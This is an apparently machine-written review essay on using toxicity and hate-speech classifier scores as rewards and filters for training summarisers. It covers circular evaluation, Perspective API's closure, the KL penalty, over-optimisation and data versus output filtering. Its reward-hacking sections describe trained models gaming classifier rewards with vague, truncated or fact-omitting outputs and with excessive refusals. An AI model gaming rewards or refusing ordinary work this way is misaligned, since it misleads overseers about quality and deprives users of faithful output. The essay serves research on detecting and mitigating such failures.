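*Safety as a Budget* (2026) adds a limit on harm to GRPO for models that read images as well as text. After ordinary GRPO, 8.9% of answers to new test prompts were harmful, compared with 4.8% after a version that calibrates the safety scores and enforces the limit more reliably. Qwen3.8-Max labelled the test answers. It never supplied the reward, but it had some influence on training because it also labelled the answers used for calibration.

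These studies show that a safety score can still change how current models behave. However, they mostly measure whether a model complies with dangerous requests, which is a different problem from hateful wording in a summary of somebody else's conversation.

### A rewriter that has to keep the meaning

A summariser is more like a model that rewrites toxic messages as civil ones than a model that continues a text, because the rewriter also has to keep the original message's point.

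Najafi, Tavan and Colreavy (2024), in *Marsan at PAN 2024 TextDetox*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for this task. They first fine-tuned it on pairs of toxic and neutral sentences, then trained it using PPO with a KL penalty and the "non-toxic" logit of a toxicity classifier as the reward. This PPO setup is almost identical to the lab's.

| Language and training | Non-toxicity | Similarity to the original meaning | Combined score |
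|---|---|---|---|
| English, supervised only | 0.796 | 0.875 | 0.518 |
| English, with PPO | 0.808 | 0.890 | 0.541 |
| Russian, supervised only | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.470 |
| Russian, with PPO | 0.800 | 0.790 | 0.499 |

PPO did no visible damage to meaning, but it did little to reduce toxicity. The English model's gain in non-toxicity was equivalent to about five sentences in a development set of 400, and the Russian model did not improve on the one quality that the reward measured. Supervised fine-tuning had probably already removed most of the toxicity.

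Human raters judged 100 texts in each language. They scored the finished rewriter 0.89 in English, placing it second in the competition, and 0.70 in Russian, where it placed seventh. These are good results for the whole system, but they don't show what the classifier's reward contributed, because the supervised version has no human ratings.

As in rewards for summaries, a weighted sum can let other qualities make up for a loss of meaning. *AMEND* (2026) describes a system that ranks candidate rewrites by

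U = 0.55(1 − T) + 0.30S + 0.15F

where T is toxicity, S is similarity in meaning and F is fluency, each between 0 and 1. Suppose one candidate is a fluent sentence about something else, with T = 0, S = 0.1 and F = 1. It gets 0.73. A candidate that keeps the meaning but is still somewhat rude, with T = 0.5 and S and F both 0.9, gets only 0.68. AMEND therefore first rejects any candidate with S below 0.72 or F below 0.70, and ranks only the rest.

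A developer could set the same kind of minimum for summaries, using faithfulness and coverage instead of similarity.

### When the reward classifier is also the test

Lu et al. and Cao et al. both used Perspective for the reward and for the automatic test, which makes the test circular. Training favours text that Perspective scores well, whether the text is harmless or the score is wrong, and testing with Perspective again can't distinguish the two cases.

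Suppose a summariser writes 100 hateful summaries, of which the classifier catches 70 and misses 30. Meta's classifier missed hate at roughly this rate in the hardest round of its own tests. Training then removes 63 of the 70 summaries that the classifier catches and none of the 30 that it misses. The classifier's count falls by 90%, from 70 to 7, but the true count falls by 63%, from 100 to 37. If 20 of those 63 summaries instead turn from open hate into veiled hate that the classifier misses, the true count falls by only 43%, and the classifier's count still falls by 90%.

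It is unclear whether Hugging Face's test has this problem, because it used a tool that can run different classifiers and its write-up doesn't name the one behind the published scores. *Dr. Post-Training* describes its own test classifier, da-electra, as following Hugging Face's example. Da-electra is a hate-speech model for Danish, and the texts were in English.

If Hugging Face used Meta's classifier, its test was circular. If it used da-electra, the test was independent, but that classifier is for Danish, not English. It may recognise English swear words, which many Danes use, but it probably misses veiled insults. The larger GPT-Neo's improvement could then mean that it produced fewer swear words, and would be weak evidence about subtler hate.

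### The end of Perspective

Perspective API, the tool researchers usually use to measure toxicity, will close on 31 December 2026. According to its closure notice, Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in 29. They argue that using the same tool for both jobs hides its errors. If Perspective wrongly marks a community's ordinary speech as toxic, a developer who filters with it removes that speech from the training data. A later test with Perspective won't reveal the loss, because it gives a model better scores for not writing that way.

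Perspective's scores also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the model, and users were not given version numbers. Pozzobon and colleagues, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, rescored a widely used set of prompts in 2023. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%.

This matters for the Quark results because Lu and colleagues took the 52% figure for the original GPT-2 from an earlier study but scored their own models in the first half of 2022. An update to Perspective in between could have produced some of the improvement, but not most of it. Halving every text's chance of counting as toxic would still leave the original GPT-2 at 26% or more, far above 4.4%. Cao and colleagues' comparison of their 0.7% with PPO's 4.4% is less secure, because they measured the first figure themselves and copied the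 second from Lu and colleagues. Updates to Perspective can't have affected the human ratings.

Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each input, according to Hartmann and colleagues. If someone had copied the lab's method of scoring the dialogue and summary together, with one of the lab's longer dialogues first, Perspective would not have scored any of the summary.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to check old results, but not to score new summaries. For new tests, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights and a fixed version. Their position paper doesn't test any replacement. They point out that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, so its closed competitors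 may be no better.

### What an independent test needs

A second classifier is the easiest check to run, but it has to make different mistakes from the first. If it misses the same 30 hateful summaries in the example above, its scores will show the same false improvement. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. Jigsaw also developed Perspective, so Detoxify is a poor check on a model trained with Perspective.

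Human raters are a stronger check, and they sometimes confirm a classifier's result almost exactly. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) reports a method that edits a model's weights to stop unsafe answers. For one model in English, the safety classifier counted 84 unsafe answers before editing and 7 after, while two human annotators counted 88 and 3. Classifier and annotators agreed on at least 95% of answers in every setting. However, the method did not use the classifier's score as a reward, so training did not push the model towards unsafe answers that the classifier misses. The researchers had also chosen the model whose output the editing damaged least.

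A developer can also check the judge before training. *SAVeR²* (2026) compares a language model's safety-reward scores with people's scores, and finds that written marking guidelines bring the two closer together. This check helps a developer choose a reward, but doesn't replace a check after training, because training changes the kind of text the judge scores.

The human evaluation in *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) was well designed but too small to confirm anything. Two people rated 60 texts without knowing which method had produced them. Average toxicity fell from 0.240 to 0.184, in line with the classifier's result, but that fall amounts to only three or four texts, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.07.

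The sample has to be much larger when hate is rare. A developer would need ratings of nearly 800 summaries from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of hateful summaries from 3% to 1% at the usual significance level. If the source texts are abusive enough that 20% of the original model's summaries are hateful, about 200 from each model would be enough to detect a fall to 10%.

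The raters also need to check the summary's meaning against the source text. Otherwise a summariser that dropped every mention of abuse would do very well in the kind of comparison Lu and colleagues ran.

No published study appears to have tested a hate-score reward on summaries with human raters. Cao and colleagues trained GPT-2 to avoid toxicity in one experiment and to summarise Reddit posts in another. The reward in the summary experiment came from a model of people's preferences. Five raters judged 200 of the summaries and preferred those from the new method for coverage, coherence and factual accuracy, but they weren't asked about toxicity. So for summaries, the third premise depends on evidence from other tasks.

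## How training exploits the classifier's errors

The fourth premise is that a better score still means less harm as training optimises the score more strongly. This can fail even if the classifier does very well on its test set, because test accuracy is an average over texts collected beforehand, while reinforcement learning changes which texts the classifier has to score.

Suppose the classifier gives one in a thousand of the summariser's outputs a far better score than it should. On a test set, these errors lower accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. In training, those outputs get the highest rewards, so PPO makes them more likely. The classifier's error rate then rises above the rate measured on the test set, although the classifier hasn't changed. This is reward hacking, and it doesn't require the model to have anything like an intention to cheat.

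### Mislabelled data, accidental correlations and unfamiliar inputs

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trace the classifier errors that training exploits to three sources: mislabelled data, accidental correlations and inputs unlike the training data. They demonstrate each with Sudoku, because a program can check whether a finished grid is valid. Their model read the first part of a grid and wrote the rest. The reward was a classifier's estimated probability that the grid was valid.

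In the test of mislabelled data, the classifier learned from a million grids, half labelled valid and half invalid. The "valid" half included 500 invalid grids, or 0.05% of the whole dataset. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test grids, but it accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the model's outputs ended in 7. The average reward was above 0.8, yet fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A model that imitated the "valid" examples, including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

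The errors did so much damage because they all followed the same pattern. Something similar could happen with hate-speech labels if annotators hurried through the longest texts and marked hateful ones as harmless. The classifier might then treat length as a sign of harmlessness, and the policy could raise its reward by writing longer summaries. In the older datasets that Meta's classifier was trained on, 0.05% of the entries would be only 234.

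A reward model can learn accidental correlations even when the labels are correct. Pang and colleagues also trained a Chinese-to-English translation model on a reward learned from experts' marks of translation errors. The experts had found nothing wrong with 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") in their data, so an ellipsis earned a high reward. By the end of training, more than three quarters of the translations contained one. In another run, the model favoured the word "conduct" and wrote that countries reporting Zika "have been able to conduct the evidence".

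In hate-speech data, the names of religious or ethnic groups often appear in abuse, so a classifier may give a lower score to any text that mentions a group. A summariser trained on these scores could then learn to leave out details such as someone wanting to swap shifts to go to Friday prayers. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) describes a toxicity reward designed to reduce this bias.

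To test how a classifier handles unfamiliar inputs, Pang and colleagues trained one only on grids ending in 1. It wrongly accepted 0.1% of invalid grids ending in 1, but 65.9% of those ending in another number. They found the same problem when training a summariser to write summaries that every article in a group supported. Its reward came from a RoBERTa classifier that judged faithfulness with 79% accuracy. The classifier's training data contained no summaries shorter than seven tokens, so it had not learned how to score them. After the summariser was trained on this reward, over 90% of its summaries were at most two tokens long.

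Meta's classifier has a similar gap because it wasn't trained on dialogue summaries. It has also failed as a reward in a different task. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024), models trained with it as the reward earned high scores without achieving the intended result. Using Llama Guard instead reduced the problem.

### How much the KL penalty protects

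The KL penalty is the standard defence, and Ziegler and colleagues' formula for perfect training shows how far it can help. Written out in full, it is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no policy can do better, solve this formula for r and put the result into the average penalised reward of any policy π:

E[ r − β · log(π/π_ref) ] = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

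Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the average is highest when π equals π*.

Suppose one type of summary has probability p under the reference model, and its reward is Δ points higher than every other summary's. Perfect training multiplies the odds of that type by exp(Δ/β). With p = 0.1% and Δ = 3, the odds start at 1 to 999. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds by about 20, and the type rises to about 2% of outputs. At β = 0.3, it multiplies them by about 22,000, and the type rises to 96%.

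The calculation is more useful if the summariser also produces some hateful summaries for training to remove. In this example, 3% of its summaries are hateful and score 3 points below ordinary ones, while 0.1% are bad summaries that the classifier overrates by 3 points.

| Type of summary | Reward | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | −3 | 3% | 0.15% | 0.005% | below 0.00001% |
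| Ordinary | 0 | 96.9% | 97.8% | 70.6% | 4.2% |
| Overrated | +3 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 29.4% | 95.8% |

At β = 1, training has already removed 95% of the hate. Lowering β to 0.3 removes most of what is left, but it also replaces nearly all the ordinary summaries with ones the classifier overrates. The average reward rises from 0.06 to 2.87, so a developer who picked β by average reward would choose the worst of the three runs. It is safer to use the largest β that brings hate down to an acceptable level.

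The overrated type reaches half of all outputs when β = Δ / ln((1 − p)/p), which is 0.43 here. If it were a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, it would still reach half once β fell to 0.22. Rarity therefore gives less protection than one might expect, and the size of the overrating matters more. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the reward correctly ranks the two outputs that make up 98% of the text but is highest for a third, poor output.

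There is also no single value of β that is safe for every reward. When the reward is a probability, one summary can outscore another by at most 1, but a gap of 1 at β = 0.1 has the same effect as a gap of 3 logits at β = 0.3.

Real training usually stops well short of π*, partly because PPO can reinforce only what the policy writes. If the policy writes a certain type of summary 0.1% of the time, that type has about a 15% chance of appearing at least once in the course lab's 160 training summaries. Each run in *Jev-as-a-Reward* has 76,800 outputs, which would include about 77 such summaries. A short run that doesn't appear to exploit the classifier's errors is therefore weak evidence that a longer run won't either.

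### When the KL penalty fails

The penalty is weakest against faults that the reference model already has. Suppose the reference model leaves an insult out of one summary in ten. If training makes the model leave it out every time, such summaries become ten times as likely, and at β = 0.1 the penalty lowers the reward by 0.23 points. If omitting Pete's remark about Muslims raises the logit by 1.2 points, as in the earlier illustration, the gain is much larger than the penalty. Every summariser leaves things out, so the penalty does little to prevent it from leaving out the wrong ones.

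Some researchers replace the KL divergence with a measure that penalises rare text more heavily. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues for the chi-squared divergence. When a type of summary rises from 0.1% to 96% of outputs, the KL divergence is 6.4 and the chi-squared divergence is over 900. For the habit of omission, the values are only 2.3 and 9, so switching to chi-squared would help much more against strange text than against missing facts.

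A more extreme failure is possible when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not much rarer than large ones. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and being no more useful. This is possible because the policy can produce a rare output much more often without moving far from the reference model. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to 1% adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence from the reference model, but if the classifier overrates that output by 1,000 points, the average reward rises by 10.

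Heavy-tailed errors are probably not the main danger for a hate score. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found no clear sign of heavy tails. A reward with an upper limit rules out the extreme case, but the raw logit has no upper limit. They also prove that a KL penalty is enough when the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, though they doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality. The example in the table has no heavy tails, only a β that is too small.

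*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without fixing the reward itself. That seems right. The penalty holds back good and bad changes equally, since the formula contains only the reward.

### Does more training always make things worse?

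Over-optimisation occurs when the reward keeps rising while quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed it in their Reddit summariser in 2020. Light training produced summaries that people liked better, but heavier training made them worse, until a higher reward went with a lower human preference. One heavily trained model summarised a post about an unrepaired fridge as a complaint about "this dumbass shitty ass landlord behavior". Its reward model had learned from people's preferences, so optimising even a score designed to reflect what people like can add the rudeness that a hate-speech score is supposed to remove.

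Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large reward model played the part of people and labelled data for smaller ones. When they trained a policy against a small model, the large model's score followed this curve:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and a and b are constants fitted to each experiment. Quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the slope is zero, and falls back to its starting level at d = e^(a/b). The second value of d is e times the first, which makes the KL divergence about 7.4 times as large. So if quality peaks at a KL divergence of 10, the whole gain is gone at about 74.

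Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data gave better results, while a larger policy over-optimised no more than a smaller one. In their experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not improve the quality the policy reached at a given distance from the original policy, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far training can safely move a policy from its starting point. The gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as much data therefore justifies adding only about 2.3 to the KL divergence. Their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons, closely fit this formula. The formula doesn't apply directly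 to a hate-speech classifier, which learns from labelled single texts, but it is a reason to doubt that more labels of the same kind would make heavy training safe.

The rise and fall does not always happen. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is too high by the same amount for every text still ranks all texts correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Harm depends on whether training favours the errors.

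*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) reports a case where a classifier reward worked well. The classifier judged whether a news article supported its summary. Training an 11-billion-parameter summariser with this reward raised the share of its summaries that the classifier accepted from 64% to 95%. Human raters were much stricter, but the share they found fully supported also rose, from 27% to 57%. They also judged that the summaries covered the important points better after training.

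The same reward failed with a 220-million-parameter model, which hacked it by writing summaries half as long as the human-written ones. The researchers suggest that larger models are less prone to this. The lab's FLAN-T5 is close in size to the small model, so it may be more vulnerable than a modern summariser.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* gives the best recent evidence on safety scores. A judge supplied the reward, and a separate classifier that never did so measured the harm that the judge had confidently passed as safe. This missed harm became rarer in all 11 runs that used the judge's probability as the reward, but in most of them it fell more slowly than the harm the judge could detect, so it made up a growing share of what remained. Missed harm increased in both runs that used a simple pass or fail instead of the probability.

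A safety score can keep reducing harm under fairly heavy training, at least for 300 steps, but the judge that produces the score becomes less reliable at measuring that reduction. If a hate score behaves the same way, a developer who screens the trained summariser's output with the same classifier will catch a smaller share of the remaining hate than before training.

### What hacking a hate score could look like

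No published experiment appears to document a summariser exploiting a hate-speech classifier's errors, so the likely forms of exploitation have to be inferred from how models behaved when trained on other rewards.

Vague wording is one way for a summariser to score well. It could turn Omar and Pete's quarrel into "Two colleagues discussed their shifts", which is true and safe. Models trained with a faithfulness reward have become vague in this way. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer questions from supplied passages, rewarding the share of sentences that the passages supported. They also tried two common defences.

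| Training | Reward | Words per answer | Text copied from the passages | Sentences that add nothing to the question | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 74 | 38.8% | 21.5% | 6.1% |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 14 | 72.8% | 18.1% | 0% |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3 | 60 | 39.2% | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 37 | 11.8% | 67.4% | 64.5% |

Each defence blocked one shortcut but made another available. This supports the earlier concern that adding a faithfulness reward to a hate-speech score could push a summariser towards short, bland text.

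Training is also likely to make the summariser drop events. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model summarised information about a user from several sources. When the reward was the log-probability of a correct prediction about that user, the summaries concentrated on the user's activities and left out most of the rest. A hate score similarly favours a summary that keeps the shift swap and drops the threat.

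Forced pleasantness would produce a summary such as "Omar and Pete had a friendly chat about shifts". The evidence for it is weaker. Ziegler and colleagues' cheerful model shows that rewarding tone without a KL penalty can ruin text, but that model continued stories and had no source text to misreport. Excessive caution is better documented. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the known forms of reward hacking. A summariser could show it by refusing to summarise any heated conversation.

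Some evidence suggests that obvious hacks don't appear everywhere. For *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), two of the authors read 200 summaries from models rewarded for covering the right topics and found none that kept repeating topic words, so the true rate is probably below 1.5%. They were looking only for that hack, though, and vagueness is harder to spot than repetition.

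The classifier was wrong about the Sudoku grids ending in 7, but it is right that a vague or incomplete summary such as "Two colleagues discussed their shifts" contains no hate. The problem is that this judgement is the whole reward, so a better classifier would not prevent vague summaries. It would help with summaries that stay hostile while their scores improve, because only those exploit a false negative.

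### Which remedies help

Early stopping is the easiest remedy, but the reward keeps rising, so the developer needs another signal to decide when to stop, such as readers' ratings of versions saved during training. Miao and colleagues automate this by training a special reward model and comparing its internal representation of each new output with those of outputs from before reinforcement learning. Hacked outputs tend to be statistical outliers, so a rising share of outliers suggests hacking. This method should be better at detecting strange text than ordinary-looking summaries that leave out a fact. Early stopping also does little against a hack that appears in the first few updates.

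Using several classifiers helps if they make different mistakes. In the earlier example, a type of summary with a score advantage of 3 grew from 0.1% to 96% of outputs at β = 0.3. If a second classifier gives it no advantage, averaging the two scores halves its advantage to 1.5, and the type reaches only 13%. Using the lower of the two scores would remove the advantage altogether. But if both classifiers overrate the same text, neither method helps.

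Safety classifiers share many of their mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* reports that its judge confidently passed 30 harmful answers in a human-labelled test. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30, but would have missed only about 3 if the two models' errors were unrelated. The best of the stronger language models tested caught only one of another ten answers that the judge had passed and people had labelled harmful.

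Retraining the classifier on the policy's own outputs deals with errors more directly. People label a sample of the summaries produced during training, the classifier learns from those labels, and the policy's training continues with the updated classifier. Vidgen and colleagues built Meta's classifier in a similar way, but with difficult texts written by annotators. Here the policy generates the texts, and because they are summaries, the classifier's training data also becomes more like the text it has to score.

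Pang and colleagues consider repeated human labelling effective but expensive. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites research showing that each further round brings less improvement. A more basic limit for a hate score is that people who can choose only "hate" or "not hate" will correctly mark the vague summary as harmless, so retraining will not lower its high score. Correcting that would also require labels for how well a summary covers its source.

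Changing what earns the reward can work when penalties do not. Pham and colleagues rewarded only sentences that the model had written itself, that added something to the question and that the passages supported. Across four models, this reduced unsupported claims and increased supported text. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstruct what training rewarded from the trained model, using the formula for π*, which links the reward to the change in each output's probability. They then look for the features responsible for known hacks and remove or penalise them. This needs examples of hacked outputs, so somebody must have noticed the problem first.

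So the other remedies depend on human checks, and the people checking must be able to see the source text. The rarer the hack, the more summaries they need to read. A random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one affected summary if the hack occurs in 2% of outputs, but only an 18% chance if it occurs in 0.1%.

A developer can improve those odds by having people read the summaries with the highest rewards and those whose reward rose most compared with the old model's summary of the same conversation. Any hack that training favours will be concentrated in these summaries. A random sample is still necessary to estimate how common the problem is. Reading the reference model's highest-scoring summaries before training would also help, since they may already include some of the outputs that training will make more common.

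## Filtering text by the score

A developer can avoid most reward hacking by using the score only as a filter. But a filter can only keep or reject a text, so it removes some harmless text along with the hate speech. The fifth premise is that this loss is small.

### Three kinds of filter

Unlike a reward, a filter uses only whether a score is above or below a threshold. A data filter applies the threshold to training documents and affects the model indirectly, by changing what it learns from. An output filter applies the threshold to finished summaries and leaves the model unchanged. It can block a summary that fails and show the reader nothing or a short notice. It can also have the model try again, up to K draws, and show the first summary that passes.

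Redrawing exploits the classifier's errors much less than reinforcement learning does. The reader always gets one of at most K ordinary outputs, so no text can become more than K times as likely as before. In the earlier example, training raised a type of summary that the classifier overrates from 0.1% to 96% of outputs. With K = 4, redrawing could raise it to at most 0.4%.

Drawing a new summary whenever the filter rejects one doesn't remove hate that the classifier misses. Suppose 3% of a model's summaries are hateful, and the filter misses 5% of those and wrongly flags 7% of the rest. Then about 0.17% of the summaries that pass are hateful. Allowing more draws doesn't lower that figure, because each new draw has the same chance of being hateful and getting through.

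A filter can remove a fixed share of documents instead of every document above a fixed score. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual language model, describes removing the 5% of documents in each language with the highest toxicity scores. This avoids comparing scores across languages. But if only 1% of a language's documents are toxic, at least four fifths of the documents removed are harmless.

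*CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a tool that prepares training data and filters it with two toxicity thresholds. In its example settings, a text passes if its highest toxicity score is below 0.1 and fails if it is above 0.5. A language model can judge the texts in between. Using the model only for those texts saves money, but a harmless text that quotes a slur and scores 0.9 fails without the model checking it.

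### How many flagged summaries are hateful

The share of flagged summaries that are really hateful depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common hate was to begin with. If p is the base rate, s the share of hateful summaries that the filter catches and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged summaries that are hateful = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

The table applies this to 100,000 summaries, with s at 95% throughout.

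| Base rate | Harmless summaries wrongly flagged | Hateful summaries flagged | Harmless summaries flagged | Share of flagged that are hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 95 | 6,993 | 1.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 1 in 5 | 7% | 19,000 | 5,600 | 77% |

The 95% and 7% are roughly the rates of Meta's classifier on HateCheck, whose harmless cases are deliberately hard. On conversations about hats and contracts, the classifier should flag far fewer harmless summaries, perhaps at a rate closer to that in the second row. Even at that rate, five out of six flagged summaries are harmless. For half of the flagged summaries to be hateful, the filter would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 harmless summaries.

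A filter can be worth using even when this share is low. In the first row, the filter rejects about 74 harmless summaries for every hateful one it stops. That is justified if one hateful summary does more harm than 74 missing ones, which is plausible on a phone where a tap opens the full conversation, but not for someone who relies on the summaries to do a job.

A second classifier, run only on the flagged summaries, can improve the figures. If it has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, the share in the first row rises from 1.3% to about 16%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because safety classifiers tend to make the same mistakes.

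Developers often report only how much hate a filter catches. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of automatic moderation on the streaming site Twitch, argues that sparing harmless text is just as important, because harmless messages can contain the same word sequences as hateful ones.

### An experiment with both kinds of filter

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested data filters and output filters on the same model and had people rate the results. The model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. It continued texts rather than summarising them.

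To filter the training data, Welbl and colleagues scored C4 with Perspective and trained a model from scratch on the documents below each of three thresholds (0.2, 0.1 and 0.05). These thresholds are very strict, since they advise 0.7 to 0.9 for moderating comments. Perspective's scores are meant as probabilities, so a document at 0.06 is about 94% likely to be harmless. Only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more. The strictest filter removed 78% of all documents, so fewer than one in a hundred of those it removed had a score that high.

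The output filter used a separate classifier trained on online comments. The model generated up to four continuations, stopping at the first with a toxicity score below 0.01. If none passed, the filter returned the lowest-scoring one, so it always returned some text.

The test used 100,000 prompts with 25 continuations each. The last two columns give the chance that Perspective scored at least one of the 25 above 0.5.

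| Filter | Training documents kept | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Data filter at 0.2 | 85% | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Data filter at 0.1 | 57% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Data filter at 0.05 | 22% | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 100% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Data filter at 0.05 and output filter | 22% | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The output filter did better than the strictest data filter without removing any training documents. The comparison even favours the data filters, because Perspective scores were used both to select their documents and to measure the results.

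At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per model, and they also found less toxicity with every method. On average, they rated models with lower Perspective toxicity scores as less toxic.

However, high scores on individual texts became much less reliable after strong filtering. Raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. These included a description of a beer, which scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons, which scored 0.95.

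The base-rate problem applies here too, because removing toxic outputs raises the share of high scores that are errors. Suppose 1,000 outputs of the original model have high scores, and 800 of them are toxic. If filtering removes 95% of the toxic ones but few of the other 200, about five out of six of the remaining high scores are errors. A developer who kept tightening the filter to remove them would mostly remove non-toxic text, such as descriptions of beer.

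### What data filtering did to the model

Welbl and colleagues also measured each model's loss on web pages it had not seen. Loss is the average of −ln(p) over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave a token before seeing it, so lower is better. The strictest data filter raised the loss to about that of an unfiltered model less than a third as large, with 417 million parameters. It also lowered accuracy at predicting a passage's last word from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the smaller model's 41.9%.

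The damage was greatest on toxic documents:

| Model | Loss on documents scoring below 0.1 | Loss on documents scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, no filter | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, data filter at 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, data filter at 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 |
| 417 million parameters, no filter | 2.55 | 2.91 |

The mildest filter raised the model's loss on clean text by only 0.03, but on toxic text it left the model worse than an unfiltered one less than a third of its size. Raters found the filtered models' short continuations about as grammatical and comprehensible as the original's. However, these ratings don't measure how well the models understand other people's writing, which a summariser also has to do.

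### How a small rise in loss can hide a biased filter

Output filtering can do serious damage while barely changing the loss. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a filter that keeps sampling until a text passes. The filter accepts a flagged text with a tiny probability ε so that it can't run forever.

Let p(x) be the probability that the unfiltered model writes a text x of n tokens. With the filter, the probability becomes

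p_f(x) = p(x) · c(x) / Z

Here c(x) is the chance that the filter accepts x, which is 1 for a text that passes and ε for a flagged one. Z is the average chance of acceptance over everything the model writes. Z is at most 1, so dividing by it can't lower the result, and c(x) is never below ε. Therefore p_f(x) ≥ ε · p(x). Taking −ln of both sides and dividing by n gives

loss with filter ≤ loss without filter + ln(1/ε) / n

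If ε is one in a hundred million, ln(1/ε) is 18.4, so the loss on a 500-token document can rise by at most 0.037 per token, regardless of the classifier's output.

Welbl and colleagues give the example of a classifier that flags every text mentioning a female actor. Filtering with it would remove practically all such texts, yet the loss on 500-token documents about female actors would rise by no more than 0.037. The rise is this small because the filter acts once per document, while the loss is averaged over all 500 tokens.

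A large rise in loss therefore suggests a problem, but a small rise doesn't rule one out. For a 30-token summary the limit is 0.61, so the loss could be more informative. A simpler test is to collect harmless summaries on many topics and count how many the filter rejects on each topic.

### The case for keeping some toxic training data

Welbl and colleagues tested their models without any later safety training. Most models now get such training, and several newer studies suggest that safety training works better when the model's earlier training data included some toxic text.

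In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a web forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The table gives Perspective's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on two sets of prompts, including RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), which Welbl and colleagues used.

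| Detoxification | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, C4 only | RTP, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone without detoxification, but less toxic with every detoxification method in the table. A 4chan share of about 10% worked best, and larger shares gave worse results with steering.

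The proposed explanation is that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in much the same way as unrelated things, so suppressing toxicity also disturbs them. More examples make the representation of toxicity more distinct and easier to suppress. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxicity somewhat more accurately from the internal activations of a model trained with 25% 4chan text.

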